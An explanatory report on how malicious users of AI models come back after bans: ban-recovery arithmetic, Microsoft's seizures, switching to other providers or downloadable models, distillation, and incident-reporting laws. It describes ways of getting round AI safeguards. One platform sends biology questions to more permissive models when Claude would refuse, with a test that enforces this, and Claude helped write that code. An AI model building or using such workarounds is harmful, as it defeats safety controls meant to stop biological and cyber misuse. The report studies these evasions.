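If the provider takes a month to notice an operator and he needs only three days to recover from each ban, he loses just 9% of his time. Finding him ten times faster would raise that to 50%, as would making recovery take ten times as long, and doing both would raise it to 91%. This is why a provider that has banned an operator tries to recognise his next account by his behaviour. Anthropic built such detections for the Bangladeshi operator because it expected him to try again.

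The calculation assumes that the fraudster uses only one account at a time. If he has a second pool of accounts ready, as Alibaba did, his recovery time is close to zero.

Providers rarely publish how often banned users return or estimates of how much harm bans prevent. Known returns are a poor guide to the actual rate, because a provider learns that someone has returned only if it catches them again. An operator who comes back with a better disguise looks the same in its records as one who gave up. Prevented harm is even harder to measure, since nobody knows how many people a banned scammer would have cheated.

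Microsoft has published one useful figure, though it covers Microsoft accounts in general, not access to AI. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. After Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, which Microsoft notes was close to the share of sign-ups it had been identifying as abusive. This suggests that the seizure stopped most of the abuse, at least at first. The figure dates from immediately after the seizure, so it can't show whether other sellers later took over the business.

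Microsoft does not treat seizures as permanent. In several cases, it uses court-supervised programmes to remove an operation's new websites as they appear. In a case against a Chinese espionage group, a court monitor remained in place from December 2021 until June 2025.

### Moving to another provider

Operators who lose access to one model may switch to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to use Claude Fable to develop its own models' cyber abilities but gave up because the safeguards interfered too much. Its employees then chose an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

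The virologists' platform automated this kind of switch. Its developer made it route biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and added a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

The safeguards still kept one of the virus researchers in Anthropic's biological cases on weaker models, which limited what that researcher gained. But one provider's safeguards protect less when a competitor offers a similar model with looser rules, so agreement between providers may help more than further tightening by the strictest of them.

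### Moving to a downloadable model

Nobody can ban someone from using a model that runs on their own computer. Anthropic banned a Chinese defence researcher for building software to attack air defences, but he had already connected the software to a model on an internal network and presumably still had that model after the ban. Mali's phone-surveillance platform kept working after a ban for the same reason.

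How much an attacker loses by switching to a downloadable model depends on how far such models lag behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated the general gap at about three months by comparing benchmark scores for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with those of the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

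The two estimates measure different abilities at different times. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Epoch AI published its estimate, so the cybersecurity gap may have changed since.

In October 2026, downloadable models lagged six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so they were about as capable as the best closed models of March or April. GTG-1002 ran its campaign with the Claude models of September 2025. If the benchmarks are a fair guide, a group could now repeat that campaign without an account at any AI company.

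Moonshot tried to limit this kind of misuse by removing cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement K3.1 Pro would otherwise have shown. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer can't easily remove without making the model worse at legitimate work. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also train the model further, perhaps on the material Moonshot left out.

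Downloadable models have drawbacks for attackers. The largest ones need expensive hardware, and attackers who rent it depend on a hosting company that could cut them off. The best closed models are also still more capable, and criminals evidently care about the difference, since GTG-50020 went to great lengths to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Cutting off access therefore deprives attackers of the newest abilities, but only until downloadable models catch up.

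Distillation may shorten that lag. Anthropic says Moonshot was responsible for more than 23 million exchanges in a distillation campaign between May and July 2026, and warns that a model trained this way can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. If so, banning accounts that companies use for distillation could also delay the release of stronger downloadable models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved Kimi.

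### What the law requires providers to report

Most of what the public knows about these operations comes from reports that companies chose to publish. Some laws require reports to the authorities, but these laws set high thresholds or cover narrow subjects.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
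| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| US federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A | Online communication and computing services | Apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about | As soon as reasonably possible |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services, including social media companies | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Promptly |

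The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025. The definition covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent's attack that shut down a power station would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a provider would have to report a model that wrote flirtatious messages for a dating scam.

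California's law, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher bar for misuse. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The man who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 generally demanded at most $500,000, so even if all 17 of his possible victims had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million. (The law also covers some incidents in which developers lose control of a model or someone steals it.)

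The federal duty to report child sexual abuse material is the clearest of the four, and it applies to a single harmful output. A service that knows of even one image that appears to be such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even if no one has shared it. The law does not require the service to search for such images.

None of these laws imposes a general duty to report fraud, propaganda or computer intrusions carried out with an assistant. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it, but the summary need not cover operations below the state's threshold.
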